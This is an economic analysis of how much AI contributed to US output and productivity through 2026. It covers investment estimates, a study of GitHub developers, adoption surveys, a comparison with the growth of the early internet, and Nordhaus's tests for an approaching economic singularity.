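| Morningstar | 2025 | 0.4 | AI investment |
| Barron's | January to September 2025 | 0.6 to 0.8 | AI-related investment, imports not subtracted |
| Oxford Economics (forecast) | 2026 | 0.4 | AI investment |
| Torsten Slok of Apollo, an investment firm | three quarters to autumn 2026 | 1.3 | AI investment, imports not subtracted |
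| Эйлер, a Russian research firm | third quarter of 2026 | −1.5 | imports of AI equipment only |

(Barron's figure is a range because the article is inconsistent. It attributes 37% of 2.1% growth to AI, which is 0.8 points, but also says that growth without AI would have been 1.5%.)

Slok's estimate overstates what AI investment added to American output because, as he warned, it did not subtract imports. The last estimate is too low. *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, concludes from it that AI is holding back American growth. But when a company imports a server, the purchase also adds to investment or inventories, which cancels the subtraction for imports. Only the American part of the spending adds to output, and for 2026 that part is probably well under one percentage point.

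Even that overstates how much slower growth would have been without AI, because data centres compete with other projects for workers and materials. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* reports that companies in several regions could not find construction workers, and that construction other than data centres had been falling since early 2025. But the article argues that gains in share prices, which it links to AI, encouraged richer households to spend more. That spending would also raise GDP without making anyone more productive.

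### From lines of code to finished software

AI should affect output first in programming, because programmers adopted it early and it has improved most there. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers from 2022 to 2026 on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It combined public records of their work with Microsoft's data on who used which AI tools.

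The study covered tools that suggest code as a person types, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that complete a task on their own. It matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools, and compared how the two developers' output changed. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three kinds of tool.

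| What the developers produced | Output after adoption (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (numbered versions for users) | 1.3 |

Commits, a measure of coding activity, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. People still have to review the code, merge it and decide when a product is ready. Demirer and his colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows, so extra code is a poor substitute for a reviewer's time.

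Developers may adopt a new tool just as they start a big project, which would make the tool look more useful than it is. The researchers tested for this by applying the same method to coding tools without AI. They also compared their results for the earliest tools with those from a field experiment. These checks make a large error less likely, though they can't replace a randomized trial of the newest agents.

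The gains shrank further once the software reached its users. The researchers looked at the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores and at SourceForge, a download site. The number of new apps had risen overall since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the first three months after release had not, and a growing share had almost no users. Either many of the extra apps are poor, or people need time to discover the good ones.

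Software is about 2% of GDP, so if every software company produced 30% more from the same workers and computers, GDP would rise by about 0.6%. Spread over the four years of the study, that is 0.15 percentage points a year. Using the increase in commits instead would give 3.6%. Anthropic's statement that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026 is also about code, so we can infer little from it about how much more the company produced.

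The 30% figure could be too low because the study did not measure quality directly, and one release may contain more improvements than another. The study also leaves out most software that companies write for their own use, such as a bank's fraud detection system.

Estimates for all programmers, including those who don't use AI, are smaller. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a program to recognise AI-written code and estimated that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States. The paper's 2025 version valued AI's help with coding at $9.6 billion to $14.4 billion a year for the United States, or 0.03% to 0.05% of GDP. Its data ended in 2024, before most programmers had agents, and the researchers thought the figure was almost certainly too low.

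### Adoption and productivity in other work

The Census Bureau regularly asks American companies whether they use AI. About 4% said yes in the autumn of 2023 and nearly 10% two years later. The question then covered only AI used to produce goods or services. When the bureau widened it to any part of the business, the share jumped to roughly a fifth. Much of that jump came from the new wording, so figures from before and after the change aren't directly comparable. A company also counts as a user whether one employee drafts letters with a chatbot or the whole firm depends on AI.

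The best evidence on ordinary office work comes from Denmark, where researchers can link surveys to official pay records. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations where chatbots seemed useful. Users said they saved about 3% of their working time, but the researchers found no clear effect on pay or hours.

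If half of American workers saved 3% of their time and used all of it productively, the country would in effect have 1.5% more labour, which would raise output by about 0.9%. Spread over four years, that would add slightly more than 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Nobody could detect an effect that small in recent data, because a single revision can change a quarter's annual rate by more. The Danish surveys date from 2023 and 2024, however, so they don't cover agents that can finish a job unaided.

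### Is AI growing faster than the internet did?

Americans were paying about 0.25% of US GDP for internet access in 2000, around five years after the commercial internet began. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue reached 0.33% of US GDP less than four years after ChatGPT came out, but that includes revenue from customers outside the United States. If half of it came from Americans, their share would be about 0.16% of GDP, less than the internet's. Neither figure covers the whole technology, since the internet figure leaves out online shopping and the AI figure leaves out Google's AI.

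People took up chatbots much faster than they took up the internet. By an outside estimate, ChatGPT had 100 million users worldwide within about two months, while the internet took four years to reach 50 million people. This comparison favors AI because its users already had computers and connections, whereas many early internet users had to buy both.

AI revenue is also growing fast. The two companies took in more than five times as much in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. Internet traffic grew even faster in 1995 and 1996, but forecasters who expected that rate to continue were soon badly wrong.

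Anthropic's growth is already slowing. The Straits Times reports that its revenue rose by more than 140% in the second quarter and about 47% in the third. If revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter for two more years, it would reach about $1.5 trillion a year, or 4% of GDP. The company's target for 2028 is $190 billion to $200 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026). That would be about 0.5% of GDP.

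### William Nordhaus's tests for an approaching explosion

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the Yale economist William Nordhaus asked what the economy would look like if explosive growth were on its way. He used "singularity" to mean a point after which economic growth accelerates sharply, and argued that whether one occurs depends mainly on how readily information can replace other inputs.

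Hanson's *Failed Singularity Model* describes a typical simulation from the paper. The number of workers stays the same, capital becomes 10% more effective each year, and the elasticity of substitution between workers and information capital (computers and software) is 1.25. Because the elasticity is above 1, capital's share of income grows as capital improves. Growth then accelerates even though the technology keeps improving at the same rate.

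A simplified calculation shows why. Let s be capital's share of income and m the rate at which capital becomes more effective, and suppose companies add machines as fast as output grows. With a fixed number of workers, growth g is:

g = s × (m + g), so g = s × m / (1 − s)

If m is 5% a year, growth is about 2% when capital earns 30% of income, 5% when it earns 50%, and 30% when it earns 86%. If m is 10%, as Nordhaus assumes, growth reaches 30% when capital earns 75% of income. A rising capital share should therefore be visible well before growth becomes explosive.

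*Are we approaching the singularity?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises Nordhaus's six tests. Four of the six failed on his data, and he concluded that a singularity was not near. The right-hand column shows the tests applied to recent American figures.

| Sign of an approaching explosion | Nordhaus's result | Latest figures |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | no, slowing | no: 3.2% in 2024, 2.3% in 2025, 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 |
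| Capital takes a rising share of income | yes, slowly | yes, over the past year |
| Capital goods become cheaper at a faster rate | no | no: computer prices rose at an annual rate of 13% |
| Capital grows faster than output | no | unclear |
| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | yes, slowly | probably yes |
| Wages grow faster and faster | no, slowing | no: real compensation rose 0.9% in a year |

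AI still clearly passes only two tests. Productivity has grown faster since 2019 than in the decade before, but the productivity test requires growth to keep accelerating, and growth has slowed since 2024.

The most interesting result is that capital's share of output rose as wages' share fell. The National Memo reports that the total wage bill rose by 4.2% over the latest year. GDP before adjusting for inflation grew faster than wages, at annual rates of 5.8% in the first quarter of 2026 and 6.2% in the third, according to CTASC's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026). BEA (2026) put the second quarter at 8.0%, before a later revision. Over the same three quarters, company profits rose by about $660 billion at an annual rate, or 2% of GDP.

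AI may explain little of this. The war with Iran raised energy prices and probably oil companies' profits, and profits often rise or fall by that much for a year or two without starting a trend. In Nordhaus's data, capital's share was rising so slowly that it would have taken about a century to approach 100%. Several more years of increases like the latest one would be much stronger evidence.

Investment in information-processing equipment is easier to judge. Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026) reports that it grew at an annual rate of 37%, while The National Memo says that spending on most other equipment had barely risen in two years.

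Some of the failures are weaker evidence than they look. Computers became more expensive because companies wanted more chips than factories could make, which could happen early in a real transformation as well as in a bubble. Wages are also a doubtful guide, because AI that could do everything workers do might push pay down while output grew rapidly. If bottlenecks hold back growth until machines take over the last human tasks, as in Jones and Tonetti's simulation, productivity could look ordinary until fairly late.

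One commenter on the forum post accepted that the tests count against an early singularity, and put the chance of one by 2100 at probably less than half on economic evidence alone. The commenter still thought there was a meaningful chance of one soon. That is a reasonable reading, because the tests can detect a gradual approach to explosive growth but would give little warning of a sudden one.
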